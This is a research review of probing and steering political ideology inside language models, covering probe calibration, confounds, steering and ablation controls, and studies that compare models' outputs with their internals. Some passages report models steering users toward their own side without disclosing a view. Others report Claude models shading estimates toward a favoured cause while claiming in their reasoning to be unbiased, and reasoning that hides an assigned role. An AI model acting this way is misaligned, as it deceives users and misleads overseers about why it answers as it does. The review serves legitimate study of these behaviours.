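The usual measures of a probe's success, AUC and Spearman correlation, can't detect a model's lean because they depend only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.3 to every score would leave both unchanged. A probe could have an AUC of 0.945 whether the model argues for a $15 minimum wage every time the subject comes up or never takes a side. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) likewise notes that models encode ideology richly but that the role of this information in their decisions is unclear.

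To measure a lean, a tester has to read the probe while the model behaves as it does by default, and compare the result with a reading that would count as neutral:

lean = average reading on default replies − reading for a neutral reply

The probes described so far mostly measure how the model processes a politician's name or another writer's text. For their classification tests, Hu and colleagues added the words "The leaning is" after each statement. This cue improved accuracy more than any other part of the prompt, probably because it prompted the model to name the statement's leaning. The activations then contain the model's judgement of someone else's opinion. Pradhan and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their probe to the model's own forced choices.

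Kim and colleagues took default readings by having each model write 90 essays on nine divisive topics without a political role, and reading the 96 best heads word by word. The readings averaged 0.054 for Llama, 0.048 for Vicuna and 0.143 for Mistral, all slightly on the conservative side. But GPT-4o's ratings of other statements the same models wrote without any intervention were liberal on average. The prompts for those statements differed in that they began with "I believe that", but the disagreement is still a reason not to treat the small positive readings as a conservative lean.

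The readings also varied widely within the essays. A passage reporting that supporters of immigration see many benefits got a liberal reading, and the words "immigration can cause problems" got a conservative one. A balanced essay contains both kinds of sentence, so its average reading depends partly on how much space it gives each side's argument. That is reasonable to measure, but a tester could do it by reading the essay.

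### A chatbot more Republican than the Republicans

*The Neutral Mask* shows how misleading it can be to treat a probe's zero as politically neutral. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 84 unfinished sentences, some political ("Abortion access in America should be...") and some not ("The best way to cook a steak is..."), and projected the activations onto the layer-18 direction from the tweets. The readings averaged 0.169, and nearly all were on the Republican side. In the tweets, Republicans had averaged 0.080 and Democrats −0.086. Taken literally, the model was about twice as Republican as the average tweet by a Republican member of Congress, but Tam found its replies balanced on every political prompt.

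Tam used the sparse autoencoder to trace where the 0.169 came from. The dictionary's constant, which is the same for every prompt, supplied 0.114, the active features supplied 0.041, and the rest was reconstruction error. None of the five political features was active on any of the 84 prompts. This result is not conclusive, because the dictionary came from tweets and may describe a chatbot's prompts poorly.

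About four-fifths of the features' contribution came from feature 32143. Its top tweets covered subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl but shared a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Eighteen were by Republicans and two by Democrats. Chatbots tend to write in the same format because their developers train them to give structured, informative answers. The probe had learned to associate that style with Republicans, so it gave the chatbot a Republican score.

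Tam less convincingly attributes the larger part, the constant, to the average position of the tweets. If Democrats averaged −0.086 and Republicans 0.080, the average of all the tweets must lie between those figures, so it can't be 0.114. The constant may instead reflect how the autoencoder divides up each activation, or Tam may have computed the two sets of scores differently. Either way, a score of zero doesn't mean that a reply is politically neutral.

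Such an offset would arise in the two-number example if formal essays raised the first number in the activation by 0.5, whatever their politics. With a weight of 0.6, the probe would score every formal essay 0.3 further to the right. The order of the essays would stay the same, so no measure of the probe's accuracy would reveal the problem.

### Finding a better zero

One option is to use the average reading for texts by centrists. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found that left-wing, centrist and right-wing texts fell roughly in that order along one direction in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It also found the most uncertainty around the middle, where a tester needs precision. The centrist texts would also have to resemble the model's replies in format, or the style problem would return.

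A more practical choice is to compare the model's default reply with replies it writes in partisan roles. The tester could ask for three paragraphs about the minimum wage, without lists or citations, once as a Democrat, once as a Republican, and once with no role. Suppose the probe's readings are 0.10, 0.34 and 0.16, respectively. The midpoint between the two roles is 0.22, so the default reply is 0.06 to the left of it, halfway to the Democratic version. Measured from the probe's own zero, the same reply would be on the right.

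This cancels any effect of the format, since all three replies share it. But it relies on the model's impressions of Democrats and Republicans, a weakness it shares with the comparison by Motoki and colleagues. It also assumes that neutral means midway between the parties. The tester has to state and defend that assumption, as with any questionnaire, because a probe can't justify it.

### What else the probe may have learned

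If the direction tracks something other than politics, a better zero point doesn't help. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that when labels correlate with other properties of the text, a probe may capture the text's style instead of the concept.

The main worry with the lawmakers is that the model could have memorised their DW-NOMINATE scores in training, since the scores are public and the prompts contained little except a name. Kim and colleagues raise this concern, and their best answer to it is the test on news outlets, which a model could not rank from memorised voting scores. It could still rank them from their reputations as left-wing or right-wing, however. The test therefore shows that the direction generalises beyond lawmakers, but not that it reflects more than what the model has read about well-known names. A stricter test would use politicians who took office after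 the model's training ended, with prompts that describe their policies and leave out their party.

In the tweets, topic is a more likely confound. Members of the two parties post about different subjects, so a probe could score well by distinguishing border security from gun violence, without detecting opinions on either. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4o write statements from both sides about the same news event. Because GPT-4o wrote them to order, the statements still differ in wording. The appendix to *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* includes a pair about a deal between two US agencies to locate unauthorised immigrants. The left-wing statement begins "It's concerning", and the right-wing one calls the deal "a necessary step". A program that only counted words might separate many such pairs. Testers should run one alongside the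 probe. If it is about as accurate, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the activations hold anything more abstract than vocabulary.

A probe can also learn to recognise authors, because members of Congress have favourite slogans, hashtags and ways of signing off. If a senator's tweets appear in both the fitting set and the test set, the probe can get the party right just by recognising the senator. Tam doesn't report keeping each member's tweets in the same set, so the AUC might be lower than 0.935 for members whose tweets weren't used in fitting. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) takes the equivalent precaution with artificial prompts, keeping all prompts built from one template in the same set.

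The best-known control, the control task, doesn't solve these problems. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) explains that researchers randomise the labels, score the probe on both the real and the random ones, and report the difference as the probe's selectivity. For the best head in Llama-2-7b-chat, the selectivity is 0.854 − 0.152, or about 0.70, which is good evidence that the probe isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. But shuffling the labels breaks their connection with topic, style and reputation as well as with ideology, so a probe that had learned only a difference in style, such as Republicans using numbered lists, would pass just as easily.

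Testing a probe on text unlike its training data is more demanding. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites recent evidence that probes that do well on data similar to their training data can perform unevenly on other data. For political bias, the test should include the kind of text the tester wants to score. A probe fitted to tweets, for example, should first be able to separate chatbot essays that argue for the left from ones that argue for the right, in the same format and on the same topics. If it can't, its score for a default essay is very little evidence of that essay's political leaning.

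*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* argues that a probe's failure to find a political direction is meaningful only if the test was sensitive enough to find one. If a model can write a convincing speech for either party, a probe that finds no political direction was probably too weak or applied to the wrong layer. A developer who reports such a result has therefore given little evidence that the model is neutral.

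## Changing activations to test whether they matter

A probe can find political information that has no effect on what the model writes, so a tester has to change the activations to learn whether the information matters. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a probe on one head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' ideology with a correlation of 0.84, among the ten best in the model. But when Kim and colleagues altered heads in layers 22 to 32, the correlation between the size of the change and the slant of the model's essays was −0.02, compared with 0.54 when they altered heads in layers 1 to 21. The later heads may hold information that the model has already used, or the change may come too late for the remaining layers to use it.

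### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Kim and colleagues used the weights of their probes as the directions:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × direction

Here σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary, so the push to each head is proportional to that variation. The tester chooses the strength, α. In this study, a positive α pushes the model towards conservative text and a negative α pushes it towards liberal text. The researchers steered up to 96 heads at once, for every token the model wrote.

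Ablation removes a direction instead. If the direction has a length of 1, the formula is:

new activation = old activation − (projection onto the direction) × direction

The invented head with only two numbers, whose political direction was (0.6, −0.8), illustrates both steering and ablation. Suppose its activation is (0.2, 0.2) while the model writes about the minimum wage, so the reading is −0.04. With a σ of 0.1 and an α of 5, steering adds 0.5 × (0.6, −0.8), or (0.3, −0.4). This changes the activation to (0.5, −0.2) and raises the reading to 0.46. Ablation instead changes the original activation to (0.224, 0.168), which has a reading of zero.

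Steering tests whether more of the direction changes the output. Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to produce its usual output.

### Ruling out a broken model

A large enough change to a network's activations will disrupt the network whatever the direction of the change, so the tester should repeat the experiment with equally large changes in random directions. Suppose steering the model to the political right raises the share of essays opposing a higher minimum wage from 10% to 40%. If the random changes raise it to 35%, most of the effect comes from the disruption rather than the political direction.

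Testers also need to try changes of several strengths, both positive and negative. A political effect should grow with the strength and reverse with its sign, whereas damage to the model should look much the same for either sign.

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. When Kim and colleagues steered three models at strengths above 30 or below −30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's essays coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion kept repeating "or are not able to work". A model judge will usually still give such a text a political score if the tester asks for one, so fluency has to be checked separately.

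Kim and colleagues checked fluency and used seven strengths, but they report no steering with random directions. Positive and negative strengths had opposite effects, which is decent evidence that steering did not simply damage the model, but this doesn't show how much a random direction would have changed the essays.

### 1,134 essays on nine issues

In the main experiment, three models wrote essays on nine issues, each starting from "Regarding [issue], I believe that". Each model wrote one essay per issue for every combination of the number of heads steered (six settings) and the steering strength (seven settings from −30 to 30), for a total of 1,134 essays.

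Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of Llama's essays on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their average ratings (intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rate all the essays, although people had rated essays from only one of the three models.

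When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the output was 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The correlation was positive for all nine issues, but steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. They suggest this is because there is a wider range of positions on immigration than on trust in science.

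Without steering, Llama's essay on immigration supported both a path to citizenship and border security. At a steering strength of 20, the essay supported merit-based immigration and warned against "socialism or globalism". At the same strength, its essay on same-sex marriage said that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, then that marriage should be between a man and a woman, a kind of contradiction that a single rating for slant doesn't show.

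The researchers also tried steering on two events from after Llama's training data ended, a law on nuclear energy and a strike by car workers, and gave the model a list of facts about each. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.47, with 21 essays per event. Llama supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but the left-steered essay stressed emissions and marginalised communities, while the right-steered one stressed dependence on Russia and China. Llama can't have produced this difference by repeating stock phrases it had memorised about these events. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* also reports steering eight open models towards chosen political leanings.

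### From lawmakers to judgements and votes

If a direction represents ideology in general, changing activations along it should also affect tasks other than essay writing. Zhang tested this in 2025 on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, using directions learned from lawmakers' names, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

In the bias-detection task, the models classified 240 policy statements, which GPT-4o-mini had written in the voices of 40 lawmakers, as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered it strongly to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered it strongly to the right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since everything looks further right to someone who has moved left.

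The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative number means steering to the left produced more "conservative" labels.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

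The direction clearly affects this task, but not always in the same way. Llama-3.1 mostly gave more "liberal" labels when steered to the left, and its correlation changed sign at 32 heads. Each correlation is based on only seven steering strengths. With seven points, unrelated variables have a correlation above 0.75 or below −0.75 about 5% of the time, so the weaker correlations are little evidence of an effect.

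Zhang infers that Llama-3.1 treats its own ideology and the bias of a text as the same thing. A simpler possibility is that steering makes the model more or less likely to output the words "liberal" and "conservative", regardless of how it processes the statement. Having the models answer with arbitrary labels such as A and B would help distinguish these explanations.

Steering along the directions worked less well for voting. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked, in 40 wordings, whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. As liberals, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. As conservatives, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on a different part of the model's political knowledge.

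In a 2026 master's thesis, Zhang reports the same text experiments but offers another explanation for the voting result. The instruction to answer "as a conservative" may fix the model's internal state so firmly that steering can't shift it. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model represents voting and ideology separately. Asking about the vote without assigning a role would be a simple way to test this explanation.

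In the thesis, Zhang also applied the text-based directions to the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images, as it processed official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The average reading for each portrait correlated with the member's DW-NOMINATE score at 0.54. Zhang acknowledges that the model may simply have recognised many of the faces. Zhang then added the directions to Janus-Pro, which generates images, and reports that this changed the people and style in its pictures.

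### Invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the direction learned from the tweets of members of Congress. Tam shifted the activations at layer 18, where the direction was already stable and a change could still affect later layers. The shift was 15% to 30% of the activation's length. The model completed 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects, and Tam shows five of them in detail.

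| Unfinished sentence | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | Higher earnings for 41 million workers | A cost of $1,200 a year for the average family | Gains for workers, with higher costs and possible job losses |
| Medicare for All would… | Fairer and more effective healthcare | "A nightmare for taxpayers" | A step back for patients and doctors |
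| Bernie Sanders represents… | A champion of the working class | "The radical left" | Vermont in the US Senate |
| Repealing Obamacare would… | A "reckless" move | Higher costs for people who are already ill | A public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | A "grave threat" to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though legal | A disaster for American democracy |

Steering reversed the stance on the minimum wage and Medicare, and changed the register (tone and vocabulary) on Sanders. Tam also counts the Obamacare answers as a change of register, because both oppose repeal and only the sources differ, a Democratic senator in one and medical charities in the other. They could equally count as a failure, since steering to the right should have produced support for repeal. The Supreme Court answers look worse, because the left-steered answer condemns adding seats, which is mainly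 a Democratic idea, while the right-steered one defends its legality. Tam does not report how many of the 150 completions moved as intended, so the examples show what steering can do but not how reliably.

Some completions attributed invented statements to real people. The right-steered answer on Medicare quoted a Republican congressman predicting a tax increase of 20% to 30%, and the left-steered answer on the Supreme Court quoted Barack Obama. Tam could not trace either statement. The speakers' politics usually matched the steering, which suggests that the steered direction is linked to the model's knowledge of who belongs to which side. But a false byline also appeared when Tam removed the direction, so partisan steering may not cause the model to invent sources. Llama may do it whenever an unfinished sentence resembles the start of a news article. Counting the invented sources that appear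 with no steering, and with steering in random directions, would help test this.

Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Asked for the best places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on home energy barely changed. This is some evidence that steering does more than disrupt the model's answers indiscriminately.

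### What ablation left behind

If the direction were the source of the model's partisan answers, removing it should make them neutral. The answers on Sanders and the minimum wage did become neutral, but the answer on Medicare still sounded conservative and the one on Obamacare still leaned left.

Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. Training may have given the model a general left lean that is spread throughout its weights rather than contained in a single direction. Partisanship may occupy several directions, and the probe may have found only the strongest. Layers after layer 18 may also rebuild the partisan signal from other information.

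A general left lean can't explain the conservative answer on Medicare. The other two explanations are easier to test. A tester could look for further directions by fitting a new probe after each ablation and removing the direction it finds, until no probe can distinguish the parties. The tester could also repeat the ablation at every layer after 18 to keep those layers from rebuilding the signal.

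Another problem is that ablation sets the reading to zero, while *The Neutral Mask* found that the same model's normal reading was 0.169, even though its replies were balanced. If the 150 sentences start from a similar reading, removing the direction pushes the model to the left by about the difference between the average readings for Republican and Democratic tweets. A better ablation would set the reading to that of a neutral reply in the same format.

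### English directions in other languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) measured the political views of seven open-weight models and then tried to change them. They gave the models the Political Compass test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. Larger models were generally further towards the libertarian left, and English answers were among the furthest in that direction. Turkish answers from the smaller Aya Expanse model were on the authoritarian right. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages on both axes.

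The steering experiment used only Llama-3.1-8B. The team took 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English and used probes to find the 256 attention heads whose activations best separated the two groups. For each head, they subtracted the average activation for one side from the average for the other and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a steering direction. Adding these directions to the heads' activations moved the model's English scores towards the chosen side under all 11 wordings. The English directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

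This suggests that the model's political representations are partly shared between languages. But the steered model often gave no usable answer. The table shows how many of the 62 statements this affected, on average, in three of the languages.

| Language | No steering | Conservative, strength 30 | Liberal, strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
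| Romanian | 2.9 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

In Romanian, more than half of the test answers were missing for pushes in both directions. If missing answers add nothing to the score, they move it towards the centre, which looks like a successful push to the right when the model starts on the left. The English result is much more reliable, but a push that only made the model more willing to agree could also have moved its score.

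### Can steering explain the ordinary lean?

These experiments show that the directions can change a model's output, but not that they produce the political lean the model has without intervention. Similarly, telling a model to write as a conservative changes its essays but doesn't explain its default views.

The size of the steering change further weakens the inference. Gurgurov and colleagues multiplied the steering strength by σ, the standard deviation of a head's readings along the direction, so a strength of 25 moves the reading by 25 standard deviations. By comparison, the average Republican and Democratic tweets in Tam's study were about two standard deviations apart, along a different direction in a model of the same type. Ordinary text would almost never put the model in the state that steering creates.

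### Different directions with the same effect

Successful steering doesn't even show that the tester has found the direction the model uses. Suppose later layers use only the first number in the two-number head. Adding (0.6, −0.8), (0.6, 0) or (0.6, 0.8) would then have the same effect on the output, although the first and last directions are more than 90 degrees apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately:

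change in scores ≈ α × J × v

Here v is the steering direction, and J is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If a direction w has no effect, then J × w = 0, and adding any amount of w to v leaves the output scores unchanged, so infinitely many directions steer the model equally well. This argument holds only approximately for real networks, and J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect in one conversation may have one in another.

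The experiments covered five traits in two models, including formality and sentiment but not politics. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering direction changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. For sentiment in Llama, two methods produced directions that pointed largely away from each other (a cosine of −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite), yet the resulting texts differed by just 0.19 standard deviations. The texts would also be similar if neither direction had much effect, so the comparison should include scores for unsteered text.

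When the random additions were as long as the steering direction, they changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The experiments therefore show only that different changes to the activations can produce similar results on a measure of one trait, not that they have the same effect on the output. This is still a serious problem for political tests, because most of them also reduce the output to a single score.

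The two-number head also shows how steering along a direction can have a large effect while ablating the same direction has almost none. If later layers use only the first number, the relevant change from steering was from 0.2 to 0.5. Ablation changed that number only from 0.2 to 0.224, because the probe had given much of its weight to the second number. Something similar could have contributed to Tam's uneven results.

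A tester can link a direction to a model's ordinary lean only if the model has such a lean. Suppose a chatbot sides with raising the minimum wage in 80% of its replies to users who ask for advice. The tester would set the activations' value along the direction to a neutral level, leave everything else alone and ask again. If the share fell to 50%, but didn't fall that way when the tester changed random directions instead, and replies on other subjects were no worse, that would be good evidence that the lean depends on that direction. If the share stayed at 80%, either the lean comes from somewhere else or later layers have restored it.

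## Studies that compare a model's outputs with its internals

To learn whether political information inside a model affects its replies, a tester has to measure both in the same model. In an early attempt, *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 13 open models which word in a pair was "more positive". Mistral 7B declined to answer when the words were political ideologies, so the researchers looked for a preference in its activations.

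### A probe trained on harmless words

Tang and colleagues fitted their probes on pairs with no political content: moral and immoral actions, happy and unhappy emotions, and larger and smaller numbers. Each probe scores both words in a pair, and the higher-scoring word counts as the model's preference. The researchers then applied the probes, without refitting them, to pairs of left-wing and right-wing ideologies.

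The left-wing ideology won 73.2% of the pairs in Llama 2 7B and 59.6% in Mistral. It won more than half in 12 of the 13 models, although CodeLlama 7B's 52.4% was not significantly different from 50%. The exception was a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on 4chan's far-right politics board. The left-wing ideology won 44.7% of the pairs in that version, compared with 71.3% in the original GPT-J.

Because the probes were fitted without political text, they can't have learned the vocabulary of either party. But they measure how positively a model represents the name of an ideology, which may be only weakly related to the policies the model would support. "Progressivism" could score well just because it resembles "progress". Tang and colleagues also didn't test whether the preference affected what the models wrote. A model could rate "socialism" above "conservatism" internally and still give a balanced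 answer to a question about the minimum wage.

### Four ways to put the same question

Pradhan and colleagues started from the outputs instead. Of their 220 questions, 50 each concern public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software engineering, and 20 concern how far to trust AI. Each question has two opposing one-sentence answers, and the researchers put it to six models in four ways, which they call framings.

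| Framing | What the prompt asks for | Replies per question |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The side the model would come down on | 6 |
| Advocacy | The strongest argument for a given side, in the first person | 3 for each side |
| Hypothetical | Help thinking through a question that someone put to the user, who leans towards one side | 3 for each side |
| Advice | Help with the user's own decision, when the user leans towards one side | 3 for each side |

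The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply from -4 (full support for one answer) to +4 (full support for the other). Their scores correlated at 0.98, but the researchers had no human ratings to check them against. A model's own side was the one it picked in most of its forced choices. The researchers adjusted the signs of the scores so that a positive score always meant support for that side.

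### Own influence and ask influence

Each question now has two scores in each of the last three framings, one for each side that the user or the prompt favours. Pradhan and colleagues combine them into two measures:

own influence: m = (score when the user favours the model's side + score when the user opposes it) / 2

ask influence: d = (score when the user favours the model's side − score when the user opposes it) / 2

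Suppose a model picks raising the minimum wage when forced to choose. Its reply to a user who also wants a rise scores +3, and its reply to a user who wants to keep the current rate scores -1. Then m = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and d = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The replies average one point towards the model's own side, and the user's lean moves them two points in either direction from that average.

If both replies are balanced, m and d are both 0. A model that always followed the user completely would have an m of 0 and a d of 4, while one that ignored the user and always argued its own side would have an m of 4 and a d of 0. Grok 4.6 did the latter when asked about cancelling student debt. Its replies opened with "No" whichever side the user favoured, and the two quoted in the paper both scored +4.

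Neither measure shows whether a model leans left or right. A model that pressed a left-wing view on half the questions and a right-wing view on the other half could have a high m and no overall political bias. To measure overall bias, a tester would also have to label each answer as left-wing or right-wing.

### Six models on public policy

All six models could argue either side in the advocacy framing, with an average d of 3.87 and an m close to zero across all the questions. The models differed much more in the hypothetical framing. The table shows their averages on the policy questions. The two columns of reply scores are m + d and m − d.

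| Model | m | d | Reply score, user agrees with model | Reply score, user disagrees | Strength of forced choice (0–4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | -2.74 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | -2.59 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | -2.56 | 2.76 | 5% |
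| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | -0.36 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | -0.60 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly supported the user's existing view. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but its replies to users who disagreed with it averaged only 0.11, which is close to balanced. Grok did not treat every policy question as it treated student debt. It reached a verdict in 97% of its replies, so the average probably combines questions on which it held its position with others on which it gave way.

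Sonnet and Muse look almost identical until they are forced to choose. Muse then took a strong position on 73% of policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. These percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because Sonnet also leans when it has to choose, but more weakly. The average strength of its choices was 1.96, compared with 3.03 for Muse.

Output tests alone revealed this difference. Outsiders with ordinary access to the two models could find it by asking the same questions in two ways and comparing the answers. They could not have used a probe, because they can't read Sonnet's activations.

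In the advice framing, d fell by about half a point on average across all the questions, and m hardly changed. The topic mattered more than which of these two framings was used. The models pressed their own side least on public policy and most on moral dilemmas. Pradhan and colleagues say that every model did so more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy, but this can't be true of Grok in the hypothetical framing, because four times 1.52 is above the scale's maximum of 4.

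### Whether the models disclosed a view

Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether users could tell that a model favoured one side. Two model judges marked whether each reply gave one-sided criticism of the user's position and, separately, whether it stated a view as the model's own. These results cover all five topics, not just policy.

In the hypothetical framing, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position when it conflicted with the model's own side, compared with 16% when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own. Sonnet stated one in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%.

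The paper calls this influence covert, which is too strong for some of the replies. A user who favours cancelling student debt and receives an answer beginning with "No" knows that Grok disagrees, even if Grok presents its verdict as fact. The word fits better when a model offers to test the user's view but favours the same side whichever view the user holds. For example, when asked whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several, Sonnet offered to "pressure-test" the choice for both users and favoured a single repository both times.

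In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give a clearer, though nonpolitical, example of undisclosed influence. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until the money would go to the good cause, while writing in their reasoning that they were giving an unbiased answer.

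A political version could have the model estimate how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate. In one prompt, the user would donate to a campaign for the increase if the estimate was above a threshold, and in the other, if it was below. The donation shouldn't affect the estimate, so a consistent difference between the two prompts would be evidence of bias, whatever the true number is.

A model's written reasoning can also omit a political influence on its answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5 to answer Political Compass statements as a Republican and to hide the role. Its agreement rate rose by 23 percentage points, and its reasoning never mentioned the role.

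### Reading the model's side while it helps the user

Ministral's replies on policy questions gave users little sign of which side the model had picked under forced choice. To test whether its activations contained more information about that choice, Pradhan and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the position in it matched the side the model had picked. They then fitted linear probes to predict that label from activations recorded before the model wrote its reply. For example, if the user favours raising the minimum wage and the probe predicts a mismatch, the prediction implies that the model's side is keeping the current rate.

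The probe was 88% accurate on the policy questions. The researchers kept both prompts for each question in the same part of the data, so this accuracy can't come from memorizing answers to questions used in training. With only 50 questions and two prompts for each, the figure is uncertain by at least six points either way, but it is still far above the baseline of 53%.

A probe fitted to one framing also worked on the others, which suggests that the models compute something similar whether they are arguing a case or helping someone decide. Probes fitted to some topics also worked on the others, although the directions differed between topics.

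The 88% is one of the study's better results. Another test used probes to flag conversations in which the user disagreed with the model. Ministral's probe flagged 77% of these conversations and 26% of the others, while Muse's flagged 51% and 34%. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, Ministral's probe would have classified about three-quarters of all conversations correctly, and Muse's less than 60%. The internal evidence is therefore weakest for Muse, the model whose forced choices and advice differ most.

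Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly track the model's general persona as an assistant. A probe could also pick up a property that many models favour, such as caution, instead of Ministral's own judgement. One could check this by taking questions on which Ministral and another model chose opposite sides, and seeing whose choices a probe on Ministral's activations predicts. If it predicted the other model's choices just as well, it would not be measuring anything specific to Ministral.

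### Pushing against the model's side

The researchers next steered the three open-weight models to test whether this signal affected their replies. The steering direction was the average activation when the model agreed with the position in the prompt minus the average when it disagreed. At two layers, they pushed the activations along this direction to oppose the model's own side.

The full dose was three times the natural gap between the average reading along the direction when the model agrees with the user and the average when it disagrees. Suppose those averages are 1 and -1, so the gap is 2. A full dose moves a reading of 1 down to -5, far beyond the usual reading for disagreement. A half dose moves it to -2.

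At the full dose, Qwen's average score in the hypothetical framing fell from +1.29 to -1.76, so its replies went from favouring its own side to favouring the opposite one. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely changed on the moral questions. Qwen's policy replies had an m of only 0.25, so the starting score of +1.29 is not typical of them. Pradhan and colleagues report that the push worked on all five topics, but on policy it had much less influence to remove.

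The controls support an effect specific to the chosen direction. Pushes of the same size in a random direction barely changed the replies, apart from a small shift the opposite way in Qwen. In all three models, the half dose had a smaller effect than the full dose. About half of Ministral's replies at full dose were garbled, and the researchers excluded them. The half dose is better evidence for that model because 96% of its replies were still usable and they shifted the same way.

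Removing the direction, however, did not change the replies. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the same information in several places. This is plausible, but the result does not establish whether the model needs this direction to give its usual advice.

### Why the advocacy result is weaker

When asked to advocate, all three models still argued their assigned side at nearly full strength under the same push, although Qwen's m rose from 0.03 to 0.50. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models compute their own side in every framing but use it only in some.

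The researchers steered the models only on requests to argue against the model's own side, and they steered towards agreement with the request. The models were already arguing the requested side almost as strongly as the scale allows, so the test could hardly have shown an effect.

A better test would be to ask Qwen to argue for its own side while steering it towards disagreement, and see whether the argument weakens or changes sides. If the argument stayed just as strong under enough steering to reverse Qwen's advice, that would be good evidence that advocacy doesn't depend on the signal.

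The researchers could probe and steer only three of the six models, and these did not include Grok, which had by far the largest m on policy. Every user also stated a lean, so the study can't show how a model's own side affects its advice to undecided users.

### Predicting how people vote

Activations can also contain political information unrelated to the model's own leaning. Some researchers use models to predict how different groups vote, usually by describing an imaginary voter and reading the probabilities the model gives to the parties' names. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with "mechanistic forecasting", which makes the prediction from activations.

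They first fitted probes to descriptions of each party's positions, which they took from websites that match voters with parties. The next step used the block of computation that follows the attention heads in each layer. This block adds together thousands of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt:

output of the block = sum over directions of (strength for this prompt × fixed direction)

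The researchers kept the directions that lined up unusually closely with a party's probe and that affected the probability of the party's name. They then described imaginary voters by age, education, income, political views and other characteristics, and recorded how strongly each description activated the directions for each party. They averaged these strengths over many voters to get a prediction for each group.

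The study covered seven models and six national elections, including the 2024 elections in the United States and Britain. It compared predictions from the models' activations and from their word probabilities with representative surveys. The predictions from activations were often closer to the surveys. This improvement was most consistent for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. It varied more between countries for opinions, such as views on immigration.

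Some of the reported gains include the activation method's results only where they beat the probabilities, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance. Ball and colleagues propose using activations when the model's probabilities for a characteristic are spread widely over its categories. Testing that rule on an election outside the study would show how useful it is.

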